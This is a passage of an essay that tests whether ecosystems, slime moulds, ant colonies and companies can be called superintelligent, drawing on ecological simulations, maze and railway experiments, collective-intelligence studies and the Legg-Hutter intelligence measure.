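An essay in the magazine Palladium goes much further than the biologists, claiming that "optimization power is intelligence wherever you find it". Its example is sexual reproduction, which speeds up evolution by letting lineages exchange genes. The essay treats this as a large gain in the intelligence of a species. Even on this generous view, the intelligence belongs to the species, not the ecosystem around it. Extending the claim from clover to a clover field would require a way for many species to store something together.

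### A memory in the connections of a network

A simple neural network shows how that might work. It has four units, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1), and we want it to remember the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). We connect every pair of units and set the strength of each connection to the product of the two units' values in the pattern. Units that match get a connection of +1 and units that differ get −1:

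| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | – | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | −1 | −1 | – | +1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | – |

Now we damage the memory by flipping the second unit, which gives (+1, −1, −1, −1). To update a unit, we multiply the value of each other unit by the strength of its connection and add up the results. If the total is positive, the unit turns on, and if it is negative, the unit turns off. For the second unit:

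(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3

So the second unit turns back on. The totals for the other three, +1, −1 and −1, match their current values. The network has therefore restored the whole pattern, which was not stored in any single unit.

The rule for setting the connections is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and is often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". It doesn't need a teacher, because each connection depends only on the activity of the two units it joins. Nothing in the procedure measures whether the pattern is worth remembering.

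The network also stores the opposite pattern, (−1, −1, +1, +1), which we never showed it. This pattern has the same products as the original, so it is just as stable.

A network can store several patterns if we add their products together, but with only four units, the patterns can't differ in many places. Suppose we store (+1, −1, +1, −1) alongside the first pattern. Both are stable, but the damaged pattern (+1, −1, −1, −1) differs from each in one place, so the network may settle on either, depending on which unit we update first. Larger networks can store patterns that differ in many more places, so they can usually repair damage without settling on the wrong pattern.

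### The ecosystem that remembered two climates

*What can ecosystems learn?* (Power, Watson and colleagues, 2015) argues that evolution can set the connections between species by something very close to Hebb's rule. Each population's size corresponds to the activity of a unit in a neural network, and the effect of one species on another's growth corresponds to a connection between units.

Suppose two species compete for food. A mutation that helps members of the first species avoid the second will spread, because it benefits the individuals that carry it. Such mutations arise more often if the first species is common, since more individuals can mutate. They are also worth more if the second species is common, since there is more competition to avoid. So the speed at which the competition weakens is proportional to

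population of the first species × population of the second

This is Hebb's rule, with populations in place of neurons. Species that are abundant at the same time evolve to compete less with each other, which makes them more likely to be abundant together in future.

Power and colleagues also assume a trade-off, in which the total competition each species faces stays the same. Without it, species could all become less competitive and do better, and the community would store no particular memory. With it, a bird that stops eating the same seeds as one neighbour has to eat something else, and so competes more with another. Species that are rarely abundant together therefore become stronger rivals, like the units with connections of −1.

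The researchers simulated 400 competing species in a climate that kept switching between two conditions, analogous to hot and cold. Each condition raised the maximum population of some species by 1% and lowered that of the rest by 1%. Before the species evolved, the community followed the climate. Afterwards, the researchers removed the climate's influence and started the community from random mixtures, and it settled into either the "hot" community or the "cold" one. It could rebuild either from a small fragment. When it started from a blend of the two, it settled into the one the blend resembled more.

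The evolved community also responded differently to gradual change. When the climate moved slowly from hot to cold, the species kept their "hot" proportions well past the halfway point and then switched suddenly. Power and colleagues suggest that some abrupt shifts in real ecosystems may be returns to a past state.

All this happened although selection acted only on individuals. In the pot experiments by Swenson, Wilson and Elias, people selected whole soil communities by hand, but nothing in this simulation selected whole communities. The results are therefore an answer to the objection that ecosystems can't be organised because they don't reproduce.

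### What the model leaves out

The simulation shows memory, but learning as defined here also requires improvement, and it is less clear that the simulated community changed for the better. In another run, after a constantly hot climate, the community kept its "hot" composition even when the climate turned cold. Power and colleagues count this as resilience, but one could equally call it a failure to adjust. Hebb's rule strengthens whatever happens often, whether or not it is beneficial.

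Watson and others have proposed a way that an ecosystem could improve with experience. *Natural Induction* describes a physical network whose connections slowly give way under strain and that is occasionally jolted. With experience, the network gets better at settling into states that resolve conflicts between its parts. According to *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), ecosystems meet the basic conditions for this and so have the "potential" to adapt in the same way, though this doesn't show that any of them do.

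The memory in the simulation was also fragile. Its two stable states appeared at around generation 525, then one displaced the other, and by about generation 575 the survivor was breaking down too. The community had begun to reinforce its own patterns instead of the climate's. The opposite of every stored pattern is also stable, as in the four-unit network, so the researchers used only starting mixtures closer to the stored patterns than to their opposites.

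In their published reviews of the paper, Ricard Solé and Rob Knight raised a more basic problem. In the simulation, any two species affect each other equally. Solé called this the exception in nature and warned that unequal effects lead to oscillations and chaos instead of stable states. Knight gave the example of a microbe that poisons a neighbour that can't retaliate. Power and colleagues agreed that this limits their simulations, but replied that the link between selection and Hebb's rule doesn't depend on equal effects. They also expect selection to make unequal relationships more equal over time.

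This problem is serious for a clover field because the simulation leaves out almost every kind of relationship that makes the field interesting. Clover feeds the grass and the grass shades the clover, so their effects on each other are opposite, not just unequal, and they produce the two-year oscillation seen in real pastures. The simulation also has no grazing or partnerships, which excludes the sheep, the bees and the root bacteria.

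For real communities, the paper offers suggestive cases but no experiment. The islands of Bali and Lombok are close together but have distinct sets of birds. Other researchers had guessed that long evolution together made each set resistant to invaders from the other. Power and colleagues mention this guess as background, and say that without a theory linking changes between pairs of species to the behaviour of whole communities, it is unclear whether the guess is right. Their simulation doesn't test it, and a difference in history or habitat might produce the same pattern.

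They do propose a good test, in which researchers would grow a community of microbes that always settles into the same mixture, then use heat or extra nutrients to hold it in a different mixture for many generations. If the community had formed a memory, the second mixture would remain stable after conditions returned to normal. Researchers would then add the evolved strains to the original community one at a time. If a single strain produced the whole effect, the memory would belong to that species and not to the community. Microbes evolve quickly enough to make this practical, whereas a pasture would take centuries.

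### How slowly selection works

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people admire evolution too much, because natural selection is simple enough for us to calculate how slow it is. Suppose a mutation arises in one plant in a population of 100,000, and plants that carry it leave 3% more offspring than the rest. If *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage, then the time the mutation takes to reach every plant is about

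2 ln *N* / *s* = 2 × 11.5 / 0.03 ≈ 768 generations

The formula follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by about 3% each generation. The ratio must rise from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*², and the natural logarithm of *N*² is 2 ln *N*. Dividing that by 0.03 gives the approximate number of generations. At one generation a year, clover would need nearly eight centuries.

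Most such mutations never get that far. While only a few plants carry the new gene, a sheep or a dry week can easily wipe it out. Even though the mutation is clearly useful, its chance of surviving and spreading is only about 2*s*, or 6%. *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, includes a more exact formula, which gives 5.8% here.

City clover changed faster than this because it didn't have to wait for a new mutation, and selection changes the proportions of existing types much faster than it spreads a new one. By the same arithmetic, a gene with a 3% advantage that is already in 30% of plants needs only about 56 generations to reach 70%.

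Inventions with several parts are harder still. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to plants that also have gene A, and only 1% of plants have A. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about one in a thousand. In practice, A has to become common for another reason before B can spread. Clover's cyanide depends on two genes in this way. An engineer can make a part for a machine that hasn't been built yet, but selection can't favour a gene for a use it will only have later.

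A successful solution also mostly stays in the lineage that found it. Ryegrass growing beside poisonous clover can't copy the poison, however much slugs eat it. Genes do sometimes move between lineages. Bacteria pass genes to one another, including some of the genes that root bacteria need to form nodules, and white clover itself began as a hybrid of two other species. But these transfers are haphazard, and a lineage can't seek out the genes it needs.

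Brains learn far faster than evolution does. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year human generation. He estimates that if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned passed into their culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are very rough, since nobody knows how much a brain learns in one adjustment. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times faster than genes.

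### Many trials at once

Counting generations makes selection look worse than it is, because every organism in a generation is a separate trial. In a larger population, a mutation takes only slightly longer to spread. With 500,000 plants instead of 100,000, it takes 875 generations instead of 768, but five times as many mutations arise.

Soil bacteria show how many variations an ecosystem can try. If each gram of topsoil held 100,000 clover root bacteria, which is plausible for an old pasture, a hectare would hold about 10¹⁴ of them. A typical bacterium miscopies a given letter of its DNA about once in 10¹⁰ divisions, so each possible single-letter change would arise thousands of times in every generation. No laboratory could run that many trials, and because the search doesn't depend on a theory of which changes are likely to work, it can find solutions that no engineer would think of.

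The same arithmetic shows that parallel search, which works very well when each step is useful by itself, is nearly hopeless when several steps must come at once. Two particular changes would arise together in one bacterium about once in a million generations, and three together about once in 10¹⁶. Adding more bacteria hardly helps, since each further change makes the combination ten billion times rarer. People can often solve such problems because they can work out that three changes would be useful together before making any of them.

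### Lineage or community

The lineage is the strongest candidate for something that learns. Clover populations in dozens of cities have changed in ways that suit local conditions, and their descendants inherit the changes. For the cyanide genes alone, this is fairly similar to shaking a sieve, which changes its contents only by removing things and involves no learning. Over longer periods, however, the survivors also produce new variants, and selection builds on them. I think it is reasonable to call that learning, provided the word isn't taken to imply understanding or foresight.

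That the community learns is a good hypothesis, and a simulation supports it. The hypothesis might become stronger if selection can act on things that persist without reproducing. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) present a computer model of such selection in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. Their paper is a proof of concept, though, and one would still have to show that pastures differ in how long they last and that the longer-lasting ones accumulate improvements.

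If the lineage is what learns, this gives little support to the claim about the field. White clover grows on several continents, and any one field contains a small, temporary sample of the lineage. When a farmer ploughs up an old pasture and sows a new variety, the field loses most of any local adaptations its clover had evolved, while the species survives elsewhere.

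## Comparing its performance with human performance

A field of clover that pursued goals and learned from experience would still not be superintelligent unless it outperformed people, and we can't say whether it does until we choose a task and a baseline. Even for nitrogen fixation, the answer depends on the comparison. A single clover plant fixes more nitrogen than any unaided person. But a large fertiliser factory makes about 1,000 tonnes of ammonia a day, containing about 820 tonnes of nitrogen. New Zealand pasture fixes an average of 185 kg per hectare a year, so about 4,400 hectares would need a year to match the factory's daily output. If the task is to fix nitrogen without machinery or fossil fuel, the clover again outperforms people.

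None of these contests involves much thinking. Experiments in which slime moulds or ants solve puzzle-like problems provide better evidence, though few of them compare the organisms with humans.

### Slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls over rotting wood in search of food and moves nutrients around its body through a network of tubes. In *Intelligence* (2000), published in Nature, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth reported that the slime mould can find the shortest path between two points in a labyrinth.

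Their follow-up, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), describes how. The mould already filled the whole maze when the researchers put food at two places in it. The parts in dead ends then shrank, and eventually a single tube remained along the shortest route. This is a different task from the one facing a person in a maze, who has to discover the layout by walking around and remember which turnings failed. The mould only had to withdraw from most of the passages it already occupied.

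Slime-mould experts considered the result "far from remarkable", according to NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000). The result is also weak evidence about whether slime moulds learn. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould cognition, notes that researchers have never given the same individual the same maze twice.

*Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes a maze that sounds much harder, based on the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each junction in the maze stood for an arrangement of the discs, and each passage for a legal move. The mould again started spread through the whole maze, and after 12 hours only the tubes on the shortest path were left. Argentine ants solved the same maze and found the new shortest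 path when researchers blocked the one they were using.

However, the people who built the maze had already mapped every possible arrangement of the discs, and someone playing with real discs doesn't have that map. Three discs have only 27 arrangements, but ten have 59,049, and the mould would have to fill a junction for each before it could start withdrawing. A child who knows the trick (move all but the largest disc out of the way, move the largest, then put the rest back on top) can solve the puzzle with ten discs, though it takes 1,023 moves.

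### The Tokyo railway

The Tokyo experiment does have a human baseline. In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) laid out 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and placed the mould at Tokyo. It spread over most of the available land, then thinned out into a network of tubes that linked the food. In some trials, the researchers shone bright light, which the mould avoids, on areas representing mountains, lakes and sea.

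They compared each network with the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of direct links that connects every city. The railway's total length was 1.8 times that of the tree, and the mould's networks averaged 1.75 times over 21 trials. On both the railway and the mould's networks, the average journey between two cities was 0.85 times as long as on the tree.

The railway coped better with breakdowns. If one link failed, there was a 4% chance that part of the railway would be cut off, compared with 14% for the mould's networks grown under the light and 20% for those grown without it. Tero and colleagues combined resilience and length into a ratio of benefit to cost. Dividing the share of failures that each network survives by its relative length gives roughly their result:

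railway: 0.96 / 1.8 ≈ 0.53

mould, with light: 0.86 / 1.75 ≈ 0.49

So the mould did about as well as the railway, which is impressive for a single cell. But a computer model of the mould did better than both. In the model, each tube widens when a lot of fluid flows through it and narrows when little does:

rate of change of capacity = *f*(flow) − present capacity

*f*(flow) = flow^γ / (1 + flow^γ)

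With γ set to 1.8, a tube with a constant flow of 2 settles at a capacity of about 0.78, while one with a tenth of that flow shrinks to about 0.05, roughly a fifteenth of the capacity. In a real network the narrower tube would carry even less, so busy routes survive while quiet ones disappear. By adjusting γ and the total flow, the researchers got a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.7 with journeys almost exactly as short. They add that the longer networks of the mould and the railway might survive several simultaneous failures better than the model's.

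*Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* cites the maze and the Tokyo network as evidence that some microorganisms can "match or surpass" human problem-solving. It is fair to say that the mould's network matched the railway in total length and in the length of its journeys, but the railway was more resilient, so "surpass" is hard to defend. The paper also claims that the mould's solutions are optimal, which conflicts with the model's better score.

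The Tokyo railway is also a poor measure of the best that people can do. Tero and colleagues observe that most transport networks grew without a clear overall design, under priorities set at the start. A fairer comparison would be with an engineer who had a laptop, the same 36 points and the same measure of success. Markowitz's comparison with a century of human work is even less fair, because people spent that century raising money, digging tunnels and laying track as well as choosing routes.

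### Ant colonies choosing a nest

Biologists who study collective intelligence often compare a group's performance with that of a single member. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison in *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests. The researchers gave lone ants and whole colonies a choice between a dark nest and a brighter one, and adjusted the brightness of the second nest to make the choice easy or hard.

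When the nests were almost equally dark, colonies chose the better one more often than lone ants did, but lone ants did better when the difference was large. Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that lone ants chose correctly 90% of the time in the easiest trials, while colonies never got above 80%.

The same mechanism explains both results. An ant that likes a nest goes back and leads another ant to it, and if the second ant agrees, it does the same. Support builds up slightly faster for the better nest, and once enough ants have gathered there, the colony starts moving in. This process amplifies differences too small for one ant to judge reliably. But if many ants happen to find a bad nest early, the colony can commit to it before other ants have built up support for the good one. A lone ant avoids this problem because it visits both nests and easily sees which is darker.

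Colonies have another advantage over their members. Suppose two options are equally attractive for different reasons. Adding a decoy, a third option that is similar to one of them but slightly worse, often makes people and other animals favour the one it resembles. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which decoys had no effect on how 26 ant colonies chose between nests. Single ants are swayed by decoys, according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*.

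A colony can therefore do better or worse than one of its own ants, depending on the question. Neither result shows that it outperforms a human, who could tell a brightly lit box from a dark one nearly every time. A colony's thinking is also not obviously more sophisticated than an ant's. An ant can walk home in a straight line after a winding trip because its brain keeps track of the direction and distance of each stretch. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) describes even the most complex decision processes known in colonies as simple compared with the nerve circuits that do this.

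### Ants and people moving the same load

Comparing a group with its members is often impossible because they face different problems. A neuron never has to find its way home, for example, so we can't compare its performance at that task with a brain's. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) proposes looking for puzzles that both individuals and groups can attempt, then finding the hardest one that a group of each size can solve.

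*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle that both ants and humans can attempt. The solver has to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only if the solver turns it in a particular way that isn't obvious. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions, for solvers ranging from one ant to 26 people.

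In Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), longhorn crazy ants, about 3 mm long, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. Some human groups could talk, while others had to keep silent and wear surgical masks and sunglasses so that, like the ants, they communicated mainly by pulling. According to Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025), the ants thought they were carrying food home because the researchers had left the T in a bag of cat food overnight.

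Large groups of ants did much better than small groups or single ants. A newly arrived ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in the direction the load is already moving. In a large group, a few new arrivals can't turn the load, so it keeps going and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory, although no individual ant has it. Small groups change direction more easily and wander into dead ends.

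People improved much less, and silent groups did worse than individuals. Unable to explain a clever plan, they tended to settle on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong in this puzzle. In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti estimates from the paper's charts that about 60% of people working alone solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 75% of groups that could talk and 17% of silent groups. The talking groups took much longer because they stopped to discuss their moves. According to the laboratory's summary, Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they also did no better than their best member would have done.

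People solved the puzzle better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. Ants did improve more than people as group size increased, but that doesn't support the line Nautilus ran its story under, "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving".

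Even improvement with group size needs a baseline, because a group has more chances to succeed. If a lone ant solved the puzzle one time in ten, then among seven ants with a puzzle each, there would be at least one success 52% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

By Giancotti's reading, groups of about seven ants solved the puzzle roughly half the time. At that invented success rate for lone ants, they would have gained nothing by working together. If lone ants succeeded only one time in a hundred, at least one of seven separate attempts would succeed about 7% of the time, so the group would do much better.

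*Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* addresses this problem by comparing real groups with "virtual groups", which the researchers made by pooling the scores of monkeys tested alone. The real groups solved more problems and solved them faster. The best evidence that the ants gain more than extra chances from working in groups is that the load moves more smoothly in large groups, and a simulation of the pulling rule reproduces this movement.

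Nobody has found a task that one clover plant, a whole pasture and a person can all attempt. Foraging might be one. Researchers could give a clover plant a patchwork of rich and poor soil and measure how much root it puts in each patch, then ask people to divide up the same amount of root with the same information. If the plant did better than the people, that would count in its favour. The pasture would be harder to test, because its plants compete for the same patches and the researchers would have to decide whose success to count.

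### Whether some groups are good at everything

These experiments test one skill at a time, whereas superintelligence requires ability in virtually all domains. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010).

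Researchers tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor, which the researchers called *c*, also predicted how well the groups later did on a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

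Both the average and the highest intelligence of a group's members were only weakly related to *c*. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when they shared the talking more evenly.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disagreed in a 2017 comment, *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They reanalysed the data from this and later studies and argued that a general factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also warned that the pattern could appear without any general ability. For example, if a few bored groups make little effort on any task, their low scores will make all the tasks look related.

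*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, is a much larger analysis of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. It again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so an independent team should ideally check the result, but the sample is large enough to make *c* considerably more credible than it was in 2010.

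Even if *c* is real, it only ranks groups against one another. A team can be better than other teams at every task and still do worse than its cleverest member working alone. Someone could look for a similar factor in pastures by measuring how well each one fixes nitrogen, resists weeds, feeds bees and recovers from drought. If the same pastures came top in everything, the reason might be general ability or simply better soil.

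### A formula for generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure offers a way to score one system across many tasks without comparing it with humans at all. They treat each task as an environment that sends the system observations and rewards and receives its actions. The score is

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected total reward

*K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter also cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so that none can dominate the score just by offering huge rewards.

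The full sum covers infinitely many environments, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose a specialist gets the maximum reward in the simplest one and does badly elsewhere, while a generalist does fairly well in all three:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
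| Weighted total | | | 0.5375 | 0.6125 |

The generalist scores higher even though it doesn't achieve the best possible result in any environment. The specialist comes fairly close only because it excels in the environment with the largest weight. If it excelled in C instead and got 0.1 in the other two, it would score just 0.2.

The ranking depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, *K*, because a task that takes a short program in one language may take a longer one in another. If a different language needed one more bit each for B and C, their weights would fall to 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist would then score about 0.519 and the generalist about 0.481. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a sufficiently contrived language can give almost any computable strategy a score close to the maximum or the minimum.

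No program can calculate *K* for every environment either, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula is still valuable because it defines generality precisely, and because anyone using it must specify exactly what the system observes, does and gets rewarded for.

### Why clover has no score yet

The choice of observations, actions and reward is fairly natural for a slime mould, which senses food and light, acts by extending and withdrawing its tubes, and is rewarded with food, but all three are open to dispute for a field of clover.

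The inputs might be light, water, soil nitrogen and grazing by sheep. The actions might be growing leaves, putting out runners and forming nodules, though if the system is the whole field, they must also include what the grass and bees do. The reward is the hardest to specify because, as with Yudkowsky's measure, nobody has settled what counts as a good outcome for a field. A field in which grass has replaced all the clover would score badly if the reward were nitrogen fixed, but could get the highest possible score if it were ground covered by living plants.

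Legg and Hutter's formula also requires the field to attempt tasks unrelated to farming. Someone could have the clover play chess by shading parts of the field to represent the position, then reading the next move from where the plants grew most. With the right code for translating positions into shade and growth into moves, the field might even play well. But a sand dune might too if we could choose the code after seeing how the sand moved, because our choice of code would then determine the moves. To test the field fairly, we would have to fix the code beforehand and use it in every game.

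A score above zero wouldn't mean much by itself, since a system that does nothing can still collect some reward. We would also want the scores of a system that acts at random and of a person given the same inputs and actions. Until somebody makes these choices, we have no basis for saying that clover scores either low or high on this measure.

### Testing groups of artificial agents

Computer scientists can make these choices easily because they design both the agents and the environment. In a series of papers that included *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016), Nader Chmait and colleagues gave simple software agents tests based on the same general approach as Legg and Hutter's. The agents moved around a grid, gaining reward near one moving object and losing it near another. The researchers compared groups with isolated agents, and varied the task's difficulty, the group's size, the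 time available and the way the agents shared information.

A group's intelligence depended on all of these factors together. Groups of equal size performed differently depending on how the researchers organised them. This fits the results for ants and people, for whom working in a group helped or hurt performance depending on the task and on how members communicated. However, the agents were very simple and the environments artificial, so we can't infer from the results how large these effects would be in living systems.

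### Whether intelligence has a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its mind is less capable than a person's in other ways.

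*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weigh them against one another. One plausible scoring system might give a machine 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give it a very different score. Changing from one language to the other reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist, which is a small example of this problem.

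They add that humans also succeed only in a narrow range of environments. We would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in midair. A dolphin could fault us for that as fairly as we could fault a chess program for being unable to find city hall. They therefore call AI a "strange intelligence", which may be far better than us at some tasks and worse at others, and warn against judging it by a single absurd mistake.

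Someone who considers a field of clover superintelligent might argue that, if human tasks have no special status, failing at chess and conversation shouldn't count so heavily against it. Kelly's list of possible minds even includes an ultraslow one that fast minds don't notice and a "global supermind" made of millions of dumb ones.

But the argument only helps someone who wants to call clover a different kind of intelligence. "Super" means above, so calling clover a superintelligence requires some way of ranking clover and people. Anyone who says that no such ranking exists can't also claim that clover ranks higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also keep the idea of breadth, granting that chess programs are narrower than we are by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and it is hard to think of a metric on which clover would do better.

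Comparing two systems doesn't always require weights, so the objection doesn't undermine every use of "super". An agent that scored 0.9 in all three environments would beat the generalist's 0.7 whatever weights we chose. Bostrom's definition requires something close to this, since a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains will win under nearly any sensible weighting. "Virtually all" is still somewhat arbitrary, because one person may count arithmetic as a single domain and another may divide it into fifty. But Kelly goes too far when he says the concept is meaningless.

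His stronger point is that no single system will ever be better than us at everything. He compares this with physical work, where machines as a class outdo us but no one machine outdoes an average person at everything that person does. He is predicting what people will build, and admits he could be wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect AI to keep a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and would drop the usual categories of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence.

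If they are right, "superintelligent" may be the wrong word for many powerful AI systems. It fits clover even less, because humans outperform clover on nearly all cognitive tasks. One of the few exceptions is that clover can sense far-red light, which reveals nearby plants. Our eyes barely detect this light, though an ecologist can measure it with a handheld meter.

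## Applying the same tests to companies, societies and groups of AI agents

Companies, governments and markets have a much better claim to superintelligence than a field of clover does. Their members are people, who have intellects in the ordinary sense of the word. These systems can take on problems that didn't exist when they began, and many state their goals in writing. Groups of AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, may eventually have an even better claim.

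### Weyl's claim, and what it lets in

In his November 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Glen Weyl said that "superintelligence is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these have capabilities that people don't have on their own. The talk's announcement, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), adds markets to the list and invites us to become "a collectively self-aware global superintelligence", so presumably Weyl doesn't think a global one exists yet.

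Weyl asked his audience to think of superintelligence as something like Gaia. This comparison doesn't help him much, because Daisyworld, a simple model of Gaia, regulates itself without any goal. He needs more than self-regulation, since he says that companies, governments and religions draw on a collective self-awareness to help large communities achieve goals.

After the talk, he explained what he looks for in an intelligent technological system. In the Harvard Gazette's paraphrase, doing a task in a human-like way matters less than monitoring one's own functioning and responding to incoming information with an internal logic. A basic thermostat meets half of this standard, because it responds to the temperature by a fixed rule but monitors the room, not itself. A modern gas boiler meets all of it, because a sensor checks whether its flame is lit and a control shuts off the gas if it isn't.

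The boiler can also keep a house warm all night while everyone in it sleeps, which people can't do on their own. If we combine Weyl's two remarks and read them literally, the boiler and a single clover plant are both superintelligences. The plant adjusts its nodules to its nitrogen supply and fixes nitrogen, which no unaided person can do.

Weyl surely didn't mean this, and it would be unfair to rely too heavily on a reporter's summary of an informal answer. His idea of common knowledge sets a stricter standard. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In his example, "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't all realise that the others see it too until a child laughs. Nobody learns anything new about the emperor from the laugh, but the crowd can now act together.

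Private messages are a poor substitute for talking face to face. Suppose two shopkeepers want to close their shops in protest, but each will do so only if certain that the other will. One writes to say he is willing. He can't be certain that the letter arrived, so the other writes back, but then she can't be certain that her reply arrived. Each letter adds one more level of "I know that you know", and no number of letters is enough. If they talk face to face, they get all the levels at once.

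Weyl gave the lecture again at Columbia the following month. He described how paid commenters in China flood social platforms with distractions to keep people from forming a shared understanding, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here*. Without that understanding, groups can lose the ability to coordinate even when their members privately agree.

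Requiring common knowledge excludes the boiler and the clover, since neither knows anything about what others know. But two friends at dinner have common knowledge, so the requirement is a poor way to tell a superintelligent group from an ordinary one.

### Whether a company is one system

In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He dates their invention to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, when an Act of Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee, and he stresses that the law treats them as people. Legal personhood is weak evidence of unity, because New Zealand has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017.

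A company does better than a clover field on the same tests. Its departments exchange information all day. Its employees share its fate to some extent, because they may lose their jobs if it fails, but unlike neurons, they can leave and work elsewhere.

Selection on companies is harder to judge. Stross says the life span of a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today, largely because companies buy one another. Such figures usually measure how long firms stay in the index, and a firm that drops out may carry on for decades. Selection also requires successful firms to leave successors that resemble them. This sometimes happens when competitors copy their methods or former employees start similar businesses, but these successors resemble the original firm much less closely than a clover plant's runners resemble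 the plant.

Companies mostly get their unity from design instead. In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) describes corporations and nation states as hybrids of technology and people, and thinks the technology has bound the people more tightly. Employees used to be able to ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but now the policy is often built into software they can't get around.

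Hillis suggested that corporations couldn't grow very large before information technology, because they couldn't hold together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had grown very large without it. He later added that the company did have a kind of information technology, in schools that taught clerks to write and calculate the same way so that any clerk could replace another.

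The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A voting puzzle they discuss shows how. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable:

| Director | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
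| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views conflict. Most directors think the product is safe, most think it is profitable, and most think the company should not launch it. The company can resolve the conflict by having the directors vote on safety and profit separately and letting those results decide the launch. It then launches a product that two of its three directors would have held back. To work out what the company will do, we therefore need to know its decision procedure as well as its directors' opinions about the launch.

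### Stated goals and actual goals

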